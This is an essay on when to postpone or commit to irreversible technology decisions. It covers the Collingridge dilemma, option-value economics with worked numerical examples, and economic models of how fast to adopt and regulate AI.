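# Postponing or committing: the timing of irreversible decisions about technology

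## What it means to postpone an irreversible decision

Some decisions about technology are hard or impossible to reverse. A government that permits the release of an engineered microbe cannot recall it after it has spread, and a utility that builds a nuclear power station will not get its money back by closing it. People usually face such decisions before they know the consequences. They can commit anyway or postpone the decision until they know more. Scholars in economics, law and the study of technology have argued since the 1970s about when postponing is wise, and governments and companies now face the same question over artificial intelligence (AI).

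A *deferral* is an explicit choice to decide later, at a stated date or when a stated condition holds. That date or condition is the *milestone*. The condition can be an event, a scientific finding, or a technology reaching a certain level of capability. A *commitment* is a choice made now that binds later action, either because nobody can physically undo it or because the consequences of breaking it would be too severe. The *default* is whatever happens if nobody decides by the milestone.

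A pause in US virology research illustrates these terms. At the time of Parson's review of forty years of risk management, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the US government had suspended funding for "gain-of-function" experiments, which aimed to make certain lethal influenza viruses transmissible among humans or other mammals, while experts assessed the danger. The suspension was a deferral, and the finished assessment was in effect its milestone. The default was no funding, because funding would stay suspended until somebody acted to restore it. Going ahead with the experiments would have risked the strongest kind of commitment, because nobody can recall a virus that has escaped and spread.

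A default exists even where nobody has written one down. Where formal governance is missing or unclear, oversight falls largely to the courts, which apply existing tort, criminal and contract law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws this lesson from the prosecution of Robert Morris, who released a self-spreading program on the early internet in 1988.

*Irreversibility* is the property of an action whose effects nobody can undo, or can undo only at prohibitive cost. The word needs some such limit, because taken literally it covers everything. Time runs one way, as Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out, so even a five-year delay to an oil project in Alaska is an irreversible loss: nobody will ever have the use of that oil in those five years. Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word.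 For decisions about technology it is more useful to sort by what stands in the way of going back:

- *Physical irreversibility*: nobody can restore the earlier state on any timescale that matters. An extinct species is the usual example.
- *Economic irreversibility*: the money or effort is sunk. A firm that buys office computers can sell them again, but for much less than it paid.
- *Political irreversibility*: going back is possible and perhaps affordable, but people who gain from the present arrangement can block it. The makers of a polluting product that is already on sale everywhere have both a reason to fight a ban and the money to do it.

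These often occur together. A nuclear power station leaves behind radioactive waste, sunk capital and a workforce with reasons to want another one. They are also matters of degree, and none of them is a reason for caution by itself. Losing a wisdom tooth, one of Sunstein's examples, is permanent but hardly matters. He also warns that every option may involve irreversible losses. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but the capital spent on cutting emissions is sunk too, and a country that cuts them by turning to nuclear power takes on other lasting hazards. So the advice to avoid the irreversible option often doesn't help people choose, because every option is irreversible in some respect.

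### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of the problem is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar David Collingridge. He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's unwanted effects only if they know the effects are coming and can still change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold at the same time. While a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to decide how to change it. By the time the effects are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow".

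Collingridge's main example, which Croy (1996) retells in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, is the car. In 1908, people could have changed the car's design or the rules for using it fairly easily, but nobody could have foreseen smog or lead in petrol. Today the car's harms are widely known, but changing it would take decades.

More research alone cannot remove the early ignorance, because a new technology is still changing and many of its effects arise only when firms build it into products, sell the products at scale, and people rearrange their lives around them. A longer study in 1908 would not have found these effects. The later rigidity arises because technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge also described a subtler trap, the "hedging circle", which Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the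 dilemma of control* using the example of energy. Planners who fear blackouts forecast demand generously and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. Because the planners count only one kind of mistake, supplying too little, building more of the same always looks safe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes a problem similar to Collingridge's, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm, but acting too early can entrench rules that do not work. In Collingridge's account, early controls are easy to impose but poorly informed. The evidence dilemma adds that they are themselves commitments,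 which may be hard to reverse.

Collingridge thought people could respond to the dilemma by keeping technologies easy to change. He thought most attempts to escape it relied on better prediction, and he expected these to fail because people at the start decide under ignorance, without usable probabilities. He advised preferring *corrigible* decisions, in which people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and correcting it takes little time or money. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he looked for: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found these in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A system of many small units is easier to change than one of a few huge units, but it gives up economies of scale, and Collingridge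 admitted that flexibility is usually expensive.

Croy challenges the remedy on this point. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could work out what it would cost to monitor it either. An engineer advised to take the most corrigible path cannot tell which path that is, or how much of the budget to spend on it. Collingridge's partial answer was that people can judge flexibility from the system itself. That seems right for features like unit size or lead time, which are visible on the first day, but judging whether the flexibility is worth its price requires some prediction. Croy's own proposal, a modest one, is always to include some corrigible alternatives among those under development.

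Parson raises a serious objection to the dilemma's assumption that a new technology's harms must be unknown. A new engine still burns fuel, for example, and the chemistry of its exhaust is familiar. Most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the forty years he reviews involved harms like these, which came from familiar flows of energy and materials. In the most difficult and contentious cases, the technology was established but the mechanism of harm was new. Chlorofluorocarbons, for instance, were already in large-scale use when chemists discovered in the 1970s that they destroy stratospheric ozone. Regulators have gradually brought harms of this kind under control, with varying success, but more slowly and after more conflict. On this reading, a new mechanism of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does.

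Parson also discusses nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the strongest case of his dilemma. The risks were hard to calculate, but control was unusually good: there were few sites, competent operators, layers of redundant safety equipment, and hardly anyone who opposed strict rules in principle. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon after the accident, and the projection Parson uses adds about 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By one estimate, American coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. Parson concedes that a few decades may be too short a time to judge a risk of rare catastrophes, and that long-lived waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain unsolved problems.

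The objection narrows the dilemma, which still applies where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends mostly on how people respond to the technology, or where a single name covers many loosely related capabilities. Parson puts AI in this last group, along with synthetic biology and climate engineering.

### Postponing is one of at least four options

Arguments about a new technology often run as if the possible answers were yes and no, and postponement were a way of not answering. But the world does not stop during a postponement. Somebody keeps building, or a rule stops them. Once that is on the table, there are at least four options:

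- *Commit to proceed.* Build the plant, release the organism, license the product.
- *Commit to refrain.* Ban the technology by statute or treaty. This usually binds less tightly than proceeding does, because a later parliament can repeal a ban and cannot gather up an organism.
- *Hold the status quo until a milestone.* In the 1970s biologists paused the first experiments in recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. The work then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes this kind of choice as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in; economists call what the premium buys option value.
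- *Let matters drift.* Nobody decides, and the technology spreads or stalls by itself. Gene-editing kits were already on sale for about $200 when Parson wrote. He saw two broad responses to a world of home laboratories: intervene earlier, at the research stage, or "give up, ride the wave, and assume it will all be fine".

Holding and drifting are easy to confuse because people describe both as waiting. They differ in which decision is postponed, and postponing a technology is nearly the opposite of postponing the rules for it. For example, some people have argued that countries should study climate change further before spending heavily on it, a policy of "wait and learn". This policy postpones controls on emissions but not the emissions themselves, so a country that follows it keeps using fossil fuels while it learns.

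AI companies' safety plans postpone some rules. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, deals with artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could do most human mental work. The plan rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, but it defers addressing some risks until there is more evidence about the capabilities that would make them real, partly because that evidence may show that a worry was unfounded. The deferral is explicit and has a milestone. But AI development continues in the meantime, so the plan depends on safety research speeding up in parallel to foresee the deferred risks before they cause harm, and the deferral becomes drift if that research falls behind.

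### When the later choice is a different choice

The case for deferral is that someone will decide later with more knowledge. It depends on the assumption that the later decision will still be the same decision. In a *preserving* deferral, the person who decides at the milestone faces the original options and knows more about them. In an *altering* deferral, the delay has changed the options, the interests around them, or the people who decide.

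Particle physics offers an unusually clear example of a deferral that preserved the choice. A few experts worried that colliding heavy nuclei in the machines at Brookhaven, on Long Island, and CERN, near Geneva, might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Others thought this far-fetched or impossible. Parson notes that nobody needed a moratorium while they argued, because only those two machines could run the experiments and both were still under construction. The physics would not change in the meantime, and the builders needed the time anyway. The example isn't perfect, though, because the money sunk in the machines presumably grew every month the argument went on.

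Cars are the opposite case. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", Parson writes, and the cleanup comes afterwards. By then, a choice that once concerned only designs involves replacing a fleet and dealing with manufacturers that have something to lose. If legislators have stayed silent, the matter may already be before a judge.

Some parties want a decision postponed because the delay itself benefits them. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which calls for more evidence served to put off regulation and protect an industry. The paper argues that AI regulation should first aim to produce evidence, by making risks easier to identify and study. If nobody gathers the missing facts during a delay, it will not produce the knowledge that was supposed to justify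 it.

An altering deferral can also help the side of caution, so delay does not always favour whoever is building. Parson says that advocates of pollution control often lose the first round or two but win later, because the damage grows too large to dismiss and engineers find cheaper ways to prevent it. He adds that this requires natural systems to withstand the damage without collapsing until the controls catch up.

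A deferral should be judged by whether the options people would want at the milestone are still available and have not become much harder or more expensive to carry out. Counting how many options remain does not make sense as a test. Collingridge called time a "powerful closer of options", but Croy replies that every decision closes some options and opens others, so the number left is always practically infinite.

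The answers to six questions determine whether a given postponement will meet that test and, if it does, whether it is worthwhile. How valuable is the missing information, and will waiting supply it? What is lost by waiting? What else changes while the decision is pending? Who sets the milestone, and who judges when it has been reached? Will those who made the plan still want to follow it when the milestone is reached? What can a rival do in the meantime?

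## The value of waiting for information

Economists first worked out the value of waiting for information by thinking about wild land. The owner of a valley can preserve it this year and still develop it next year, but can't get the wilderness back after developing it. The benefits of development are often fairly clear, but the value of the wilderness is uncertain, since it might hold a useful plant or nothing much. In an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, the analyst replaces each uncertain outcome with its average and picks the option with the higher average. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that this procedure leads to too much development, and Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

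The procedure goes wrong because it treats the owner as someone who will act next year on what she believes today. In fact, an owner who waits can look at what has turned up and then choose. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a short proof. Let P be the later benefit of the land if it is still wild, and D the later benefit if it has become farmland. An owner who expects to learn nothing will pick whichever has the higher average, so waiting gives her the larger of two averages. An owner who expects to learn the truth will pick the better option in each possible future, so waiting gives her the average of the larger amounts. The second quantity can never be smaller than the first:

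E[max(P, D)] ≥ max(E[P], E[D])

Developing now is worth the same to both owners, because it leaves no later decision that the information could improve. So the prospect of learning can raise only the value of waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule for firms, which is to make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information from waiting is worth.

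This holds even for an owner who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome. But it requires the information to arrive whether or not she develops the land, which Fisher and Hanemann call a "very important assumption". The assumption is reasonable in their setting, because botanists learn what a wild plant is good for by studying it and learn nothing when its habitat is cleared. It fails for a technology whose effects appear only when it is used.

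### A worked example

Suppose a government is deciding whether to deploy a technology that nobody will be able to withdraw. Deploying it now yields a benefit of 1 this year. After that, there is a 0.6 probability that it turns out well, for a gain of 10, and a 0.4 probability that it turns out badly, for a loss of 12. The expected value of deploying now is 1 + 6 − 4.8 = 2.2. This is positive, so averaging the outcomes favours going ahead.

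If the government waits, it gives up this year's payoff of 1. If it will know the outcome by next year, it will deploy only in the good case, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it will know no more next year than it does today, it will take the same gamble a year late, because the gamble's expected value is still positive, at 1.2.

| What the government takes into account | Deploy now | Do not deploy now |
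|---|---|---|
| It must deploy now or never | 2.2 | 0 |
| It can deploy later, but will know no more | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| It can deploy later and will know the outcome | 2.2 | 6 |

The *quasi-option value* is the value of what the government will learn, given that it does not deploy now, which is 6 − 1.2 = 4.8. This equals 0.4 × 12 because the information only helps the government avoid the bad outcome. The net gain from waiting is smaller, 6 − 2.2 = 3.8, because waiting forgoes the 1 that the technology would have earned this year.

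The quasi-option value is also the most the government should give up this year to wait. If the technology yielded 5 this year instead of 1, deploying now would be worth 6.2 and waiting would still be worth 6, so the government should deploy it now despite the 40% chance of a bad outcome.

The example favours waiting because it assumes that the government will learn the outcome for certain. Suppose instead that the year produces a test that is right 80% of the time, whatever the true outcome. The government would deploy only if the result was favourable, and waiting would be worth 3.84, which is still more than 2.2. If the test is right less than about 65% of the time, waiting is worse than deploying now. Below about 56%, the test has no value because the government would deploy whatever the result. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if the evidence it produces would change the decision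 often enough to make up for the loss from waiting.

### The Dixit-Pindyck value

Economists who study investment arrived at a related measure by comparing projects with financial options. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy something later. A firm that can build a factory now or later has a similar choice, which economists call a *real option*. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), Robert Pindyck points out that most investment spending is largely irreversible and can be delayed. A firm that invests therefore uses up its option. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Pindyck count the lost option as part of the project's cost.

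Dixit and Pindyck measure the option to postpone by taking the best result the firm can achieve if it may wait and learn, and subtracting the best it can achieve if it must choose now or never. In the example above, these results are 6 and 2.2, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 3.8.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, took up the question of how this measure relates to the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, answers that they measure different things. The quasi-option value is the value of *learning*, given that the decision-maker postpones. The Dixit-Pindyck value is the net value of *postponing*, given that the decision-maker will learn. To get from one to the other, Traeger adds a third quantity, the *simple option value*, which is what it is worth to be able to act later without knowing any more. In the example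 this is 1.2, the difference between the first two entries in the right-hand column of the table. The three quantities fit together as follows:

quasi-option value + simple option value − value of acting now = 4.8 + 1.2 − 2.2 = 3.8

A government using the quasi-option value should act now only if acting now is worth more than the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Leaving out the simple option value can lead to the wrong choice. If this year's yield were 4.3, deploying now would be worth 5.5, more than the quasi-option value of 4.8. But waiting would be worth 6, so the government should wait.

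The Dixit-Pindyck value gives a simpler rule, which is to postpone whenever the value is positive. But it is zero both for a project that should start today and for one that should never start, so a decision-maker who gets a zero has to go back to the ordinary cost-benefit calculation to tell which it is. Traeger suggests using the Dixit-Pindyck value to make the decision and the other two values to understand its trade-offs.

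Another of his examples shows how impatience can outweigh the value of learning. A project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so its expected net value is 1. Waiting a period reveals the payoff, which saves the cost of a failed project but delays the gains from a successful one. Waiting is better only if the decision-maker values a benefit next period at more than two-thirds of the same benefit now.

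### How large the value is in practice

Attempts to quantify real cases have given very different answers. Fisher and Hanemann work through a partly hypothetical case about corn. In the 1970s, a search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, found a wild perennial relative of corn that is immune to several major corn viruses. They suppose that preserving such a place has a 25% chance of leading to a cheaper crop, and that developing it has a 90% chance of yielding some benefit. The expected later benefits are $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation. The option value is still $0.328 billion, so development should start at once only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the chance of learning would start if there were any excess at all.

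The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* finds few actual estimates of the value of waiting for information. In a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty had a much smaller effect than more ordinary questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a 2008 survey about cleaning up Clear Lake, in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues estimated how much compensation people would want for committing to the improvements now instead of waiting a year to learn more about their value. The amount was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvements on average. The sample was small (158 people), and answers to a hypothetical question may partly reflect a dislike of being rushed. The Costa Rican result seems the better guide to large public decisions,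 where a mistake about the basic costs and benefits can easily outweigh the value of waiting.

### Steps that can be taken in degrees

So far the choice has been between developing everything and developing nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, finds that some conclusions about option value need modifying when development can stop at any level in between. Being able to develop only part of the land makes no difference by itself. If each extra hectare brings the same benefit as the last, whatever is best for one hectare is best for all, so the owner should still develop everything or nothing. Partial development can be best when the first hectares bring more benefit than later ones.

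To show this with the deployment example, suppose the government can deploy the technology in any share of the country, and this year's benefit grows with the square root of that share. Full deployment still yields 1 this year, and deploying in a quarter of the country yields half of that. Later gains and losses are proportional to the share, as before. If the government expects to learn nothing, it should deploy everywhere at once. If it expects to know the outcome next year, it should still deploy now, but only in about 1% of the country, because the first places to get the technology add the most to this year's benefit.

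Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves a more general version of this for a planner who turns farmland into highways. The planner can pave any share of the land now and more later, but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The more informative the news she expects, the less she should pave now. But if she would stop building whatever the news, or continue whatever the news, then more informative news gives her no reason to pave less now.

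### When better information favours the less flexible choice

The prospect of better information favours keeping options open when choices are all-or-nothing and only one step is irreversible, but Epstein showed that this does not always hold when the first choice is a matter of degree.

The best result the decision-maker can expect later depends on the size of her first step and on what she will then believe. His condition concerns how much a slightly larger first step would add to that result, and how this added value varies with her beliefs. Better information spreads her possible future beliefs further apart, towards certainty one way or the other. If the added value curves upwards as beliefs change (is *convex*), spreading the beliefs out raises its average, so she should take a larger first step. If it curves downwards (is *concave*), she should take a smaller one. If it does neither,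 the direction depends on exactly what kind of information she expects.

The condition does not depend on irreversibility, so it may not favour the flexible choice. Saving is the standard case where it doesn't. A person divides her wealth between spending in three periods. Before she decides how much to save in the second period, she will learn something about the uncertain return on those savings. Spending in the first period is irreversible, so saving is the flexible choice. Better information gives her a reason to save more, because she can use it to invest well. But it also makes her better off later on average, so she can afford to spend more today.

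Which effect is stronger depends on how willing she is to move spending from one period to another, which economists measure by the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*. If this is above one, better information makes her save more. If it is one, the information makes no difference. If it is below one, because she cares a lot about keeping her spending even, she saves less, so the prospect of learning pushes her towards the irreversible choice.

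Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think such failures are special cases. They argue that the prospect of learning still favours flexibility when economists add up a project's benefits over time with a discount for delay, as they usually do. In simulations that separated the dislike of risk from the wish for even spending, only the wish for even spending produced the failure. A related paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, also finds that a strong wish for even spending makes the effect fail, but that the effect holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility.

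Adding up benefits seems a fair way to judge one dam or one factory, because a single project barely changes how well off people are in any given year. This method seems less suitable for a decision that could make everybody much richer or poorer later, because the decision-maker then has the same reasons as the saver to care about how benefits are spread over time.

Narain and colleagues also show that it can be hard to tell which choice is the flexible one. In another of Epstein's models, a firm must order machines before it knows the price of its product, but it can hire workers after learning more about the price. Better information sometimes leads the firm to order more machines and sometimes fewer. Narain and colleagues show that it moves towards the more flexible plant in both cases, so this is not another failure. A flexible plant here is one that can produce a lot if the price is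 high and a little if it is low. A small plant gives the widest range of output if workers can easily replace machines, and a large plant does if they can't. This is similar to Croy's complaint that an engineer advised to take the most corrigible path may not know which path that is.

### When waiting is irreversible too

In all these examples, waiting was the reversible option. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, study a lake where inaction does the lasting damage. Nutrients from sewage build up in the water, algae flourish, and the trout decline. The trout recover if the authorities treat the sewage early, but if they wait too long, another species takes the trout's place, and the trout may never return even when the water is clean. The authorities can stop treating the sewage if they later find that the lake was safe, but they can't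 undo the harm if they wait and find that it was in danger.

The authority may learn something useful whether or not it controls pollution now, so Fisher and Hanemann define the option value as the value of later information if it does, minus the value if it doesn't. The prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting when this difference is positive and the case for waiting when it is negative. The difference can be positive or negative because the authority may also be unable to recover the money it spends on a treatment plant.

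Climate policy has the same structure on a much larger scale. The OECD identifies two irreversibilities in it: the sunk cost of cutting emissions and the lasting warming that builds up while policymakers wait. The sunk cost is a reason to wait for better science, but the warming is a reason to act before that science arrives.

A simple example illustrates the choice between committing now and waiting. Suppose a country can spend 10 on cutting emissions and can never recover the money. Warming is equally likely to be mild, in which case the spending achieves nothing, or severe, in which case unchecked emissions will do damage worth 30. Spending the 10 now prevents all of that damage. If the country waits until it knows how severe warming will be, it can spend the 10 only if it needs to, but by then some of the damage will be unavoidable.

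- If a fifth of the damage has become unavoidable, waiting costs 10 + 6 in the severe case and nothing in the mild case, or 8 on average. Waiting is better than spending 10 for certain.
- If half has become unavoidable, waiting costs 10 + 15 in the severe case, or 12.5 on average, and the country should act now.

The answer changes at one-third. In general, the country has to compare the money it would waste if warming proved mild with the extra damage it would suffer if warming proved severe, each multiplied by its probability. Both losses are irreversible, so irreversibility alone does not settle the choice.

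Past emissions do not always restrict later choices as much as people might expect. A government that later learns bad news can still stop emitting. It loses a choice only if the news is bad enough that it would want to remove gas already in the air and it has no affordable way to do so. The same is true of Epstein's farmland, where the ban on unpaving matters only if the planner might one day want to unpave. The damage done in the meantime still counts against waiting, but separately from any loss of choice.

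Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model the general problem, in which people consume something that may cause future damage and scientists gradually learn how serious that damage is. The prospect of better science justifies cutting consumption earlier only if people's *prudence* is more than twice their risk aversion. Risk aversion is roughly how much a person would pay to avoid a gamble, while prudence is how strongly an uncertain future makes her set resources aside today. With the preferences in Epstein's savings problem, a person with consumption *c* has risk aversion *a*/*c* and prudence (*a* + 1)/*c*. Her prudence is more than twice her risk aversion only if *a* is less than one, which is also the threshold in the savings problem.

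Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". Narain and colleagues argue that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Either way, a government cannot justify early cuts in emissions just by saying that the science will improve. It also needs to know how much damage will accumulate while the scientists work, how much of the spending it could recover, and how people value benefits at different times.

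### Option value and the precautionary principle

Sunstein uses option value to defend a limited version of the precautionary principle. The strongest version forbids any step that might cause serious harm. He rejects it because precautions can cause serious harm too, so it can forbid every available option. Under his narrower version, society should be willing to pay something to keep its options open when a harm may be irreversible and people can expect to learn more about it.

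The theory of option value limits how much society should give up in order to wait. In the worked example, the government should give up at most 4.8 of present benefit. Arrow and Fisher similarly concluded that efficient policy will generally involve "some restriction" of the activity. This falls well short of a presumption that the activity should stop until somebody proves it safe.

Sunstein himself warns that precaution can also be irreversible. This objection weakens any version of the principle based only on the harm from going ahead, but not the limited version, provided people apply the same test to the precaution itself. The principle is then most useful when one side's irreversible losses are clearly much larger, and adds little to an ordinary comparison of losses when they are similar in size.

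Option value also leaves out one common reason for caution, the idea that some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are different in kind from anything that could replace them. Sunstein distinguishes the two in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. A person can believe that a loss is irreplaceable even when she fully understands it. But if there is nothing left to learn, the quasi-option value is zero, however terrible the loss would be. So people who oppose a technology because they are already certain that it would be a disaster should argue for refusing it rather than for waiting to learn more.

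All these calculations need probabilities, which may not exist for a new technology. The OECD notes that waiting can still be worthwhile if it reveals something about the probabilities, but that delay achieves nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. Basili (1998), in *Quasi-option Value and Hard Uncertainty*, extends the theory to cases where information is too imprecise for ordinary probabilities. He replaces them with weights that don't have to follow the rules of probability, and finds that preserving the land still has extra value because of what people may learn.

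In the deployment example, suppose the government puts a weight of 0.5 on the good outcome and 0.3 on the bad one, and leaves the remaining 0.2 unassigned because it doesn't know enough. A cautious government would count the unassigned 0.2 towards the bad outcome. Deploying now would then be worth 1 + 5 − 6 = 0 and waiting to learn the outcome would be worth 5, so the gain from waiting would rise from 3.8 to 5. Part of this increase comes from the government's choice to be cautious, which isn't based on evidence about the technology. An optimistic government would count the 0.2 towards the good outcome, and its gain from waiting would be only 2.6.

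Both governments should wait, though, which suggests a way of deciding without precise probabilities. In the example, waiting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 12 if the technology turns out badly, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a bad outcome is more than one in twelve. A government that can't say whether the chance is 10% or 60% still knows enough to wait, provided the delay will reveal how the technology will turn out. If the chance could be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in five, the calculation doesn't settle the question, and the government has to rely on some other argument.

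## What a delay teaches: learning by waiting and learning by doing

In the worked example, the government gains 3.8 by waiting a year because it will then know how the technology turns out. If nobody can find this out without deploying the technology, the government loses 1 by waiting and learns nothing. A government that expected deployment to go badly would wait, learn nothing, and keep waiting for the same reason.

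*Learning by waiting* means getting information that arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. *Learning by doing* means getting information that arrives only as people develop the technology further or use it on a larger scale. Some facts emerge on their own during a wait, as when people already exposed to a chemical grow old and either fall ill or don't, but others emerge only if somebody looks for them. Chemists discovered the damage from chlorofluorocarbons, for example, by working out what the gases would do in the upper atmosphere.

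Some proposals for a delay specify what work should be done during it. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety protocols.

The remaining source of information is small-scale use, which means committing to a small part of the decision now to learn about the rest. Recent economic models of AI regulation differ on when to wait, largely because they make different assumptions about which sources society can learn from.

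### Learning from time alone

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some of the sectors that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes people more confident that it isn't. The probability μ that a disaster is still to come falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if one is coming.

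A planner should switch a sector once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance that the disaster strikes this year, times the chance that the sector is then stuck, times the damage from being stuck. The planner should start with the sectors where that damage would be smallest.

In their numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average if it is coming at all, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck with it. The probability falls slowly, to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

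A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because the harm it does if it goes wrong grows with its capabilities. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of them. The opposite holds in sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. One of their remedies is a deferral in the strict sense, because the government bars the technology from the most dangerous sectors only until a set date.

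The model's main weakness is its assumption that nobody learns by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But in their example with slower improvement, no sector adopts the technology for roughly the first 18 years, partly because the two technologies start out equally good. People's growing confidence during those years has to come from something other than use in the economy. Acemoglu and Lensman concede in their conclusion that early adoption might help people learn, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors.

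### Learning from tests and from use

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) consider a society that learns deliberately, by testing an algorithm before its general release. In 2023 they found that neither compulsory testing nor regulatory approval was enough, though testing came close to the best outcome if it was cheap and developers were also liable for the harm they caused. In the May 2026 version, they instead propose that the regulator first choose between releasing the algorithm immediately and trying it in a *sandbox*, a controlled setting. After a trial, the regulator would either release the algorithm or withdraw it. They find that this achieves the social optimum, whereas a tax on expected harm does not, because people disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what developers expect.

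This approach defers the decision until a test produces a finding, and it works only if the test is a good guide to what will happen after release. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) points out that a test in the original model needs no real adoption. He instead assumes that learning depends on adoption. If AI is harmful, the chance of the harm appearing in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Full adoption therefore reveals to everyone by the second period whether AI is harmful, while no adoption produces no evidence.

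To see what follows, suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that a harmful technology also does damage of 2 in each, and that both periods count equally. The best level of adoption in the first period is then:

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Nobody can learn | People learn from use and can withdraw | People learn from use but cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
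| 45% | Everywhere | Everywhere | 61% of the economy |
| 52% | Nowhere | Everywhere | 46% of the economy |
| 60% | Nowhere | Everywhere | Nowhere |

At a 60% chance of harm, adopting the technology everywhere loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But the 40% chance that it proves safe and yields 1 in the second period adds 0.4 on average. So if people can withdraw the technology, it is worth adopting even though it will probably be harmful. If they can't, the expected loss continues. If the planner can't reverse the decision and the chance of harm is 45% or 52%, she should adopt in part, because partial adoption produces some evidence and limits the damage. The chance to learn should therefore make an optimist at 45% slow down and a mild pessimist at 52% speed up.

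Gans's model is weakest in assuming that harm appears promptly and in proportion to use. A slow harm can grow very large before anybody notices it, as the damage from chlorofluorocarbons did. The model also leaves out the possibility of a single catastrophe that would reveal the danger too late for anyone to act on it.

Neither assumption fits every technology. Gans accepts that laboratories can screen drugs and building materials, because these behave in use much as they do in tests. He is more doubtful about technologies whose harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI may make schoolwork harder to assess and discourage students, but it may eventually give them new ways to learn. A laboratory could detect the early harm and miss the later benefit. This seems right, so Acemoglu and Lensman's long wait makes most sense for direct, physical harms and least for social ones.

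### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, assume that everyone sees the same evidence. In practice, the firm building a technology usually sees the evidence first and may have little reason to share it. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume that the firm learns privately as it develops the technology, and that the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. They also assume that the firm is more eager to continue than the regulator is.

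Under the rule that does best in the worst case, the firm pays a fixed fee to take part, pays no further tax on development up to a limit, and may not develop beyond that limit.

Suppose, for example, that the firm and society each gain 1 from one more step of development if the technology is good. If it is bad, society loses 3 but the firm loses only 1. The firm will continue if it thinks the technology is more likely to be good than bad, while society would want it to continue only if the chance that the technology is good is at least 75%. So if the firm finds evidence bad enough to make it stop, society wants it to stop too. Below the limit, the regulator can therefore leave the firm to react to what it finds, and a tax on each step would only distort its response.

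The hard limit protects society from the danger posed by a firm that is 60% confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this level of confidence *weak optimism*. It can arise simply because no disaster has happened yet, and each month without one leaves the firm just confident enough to carry on.

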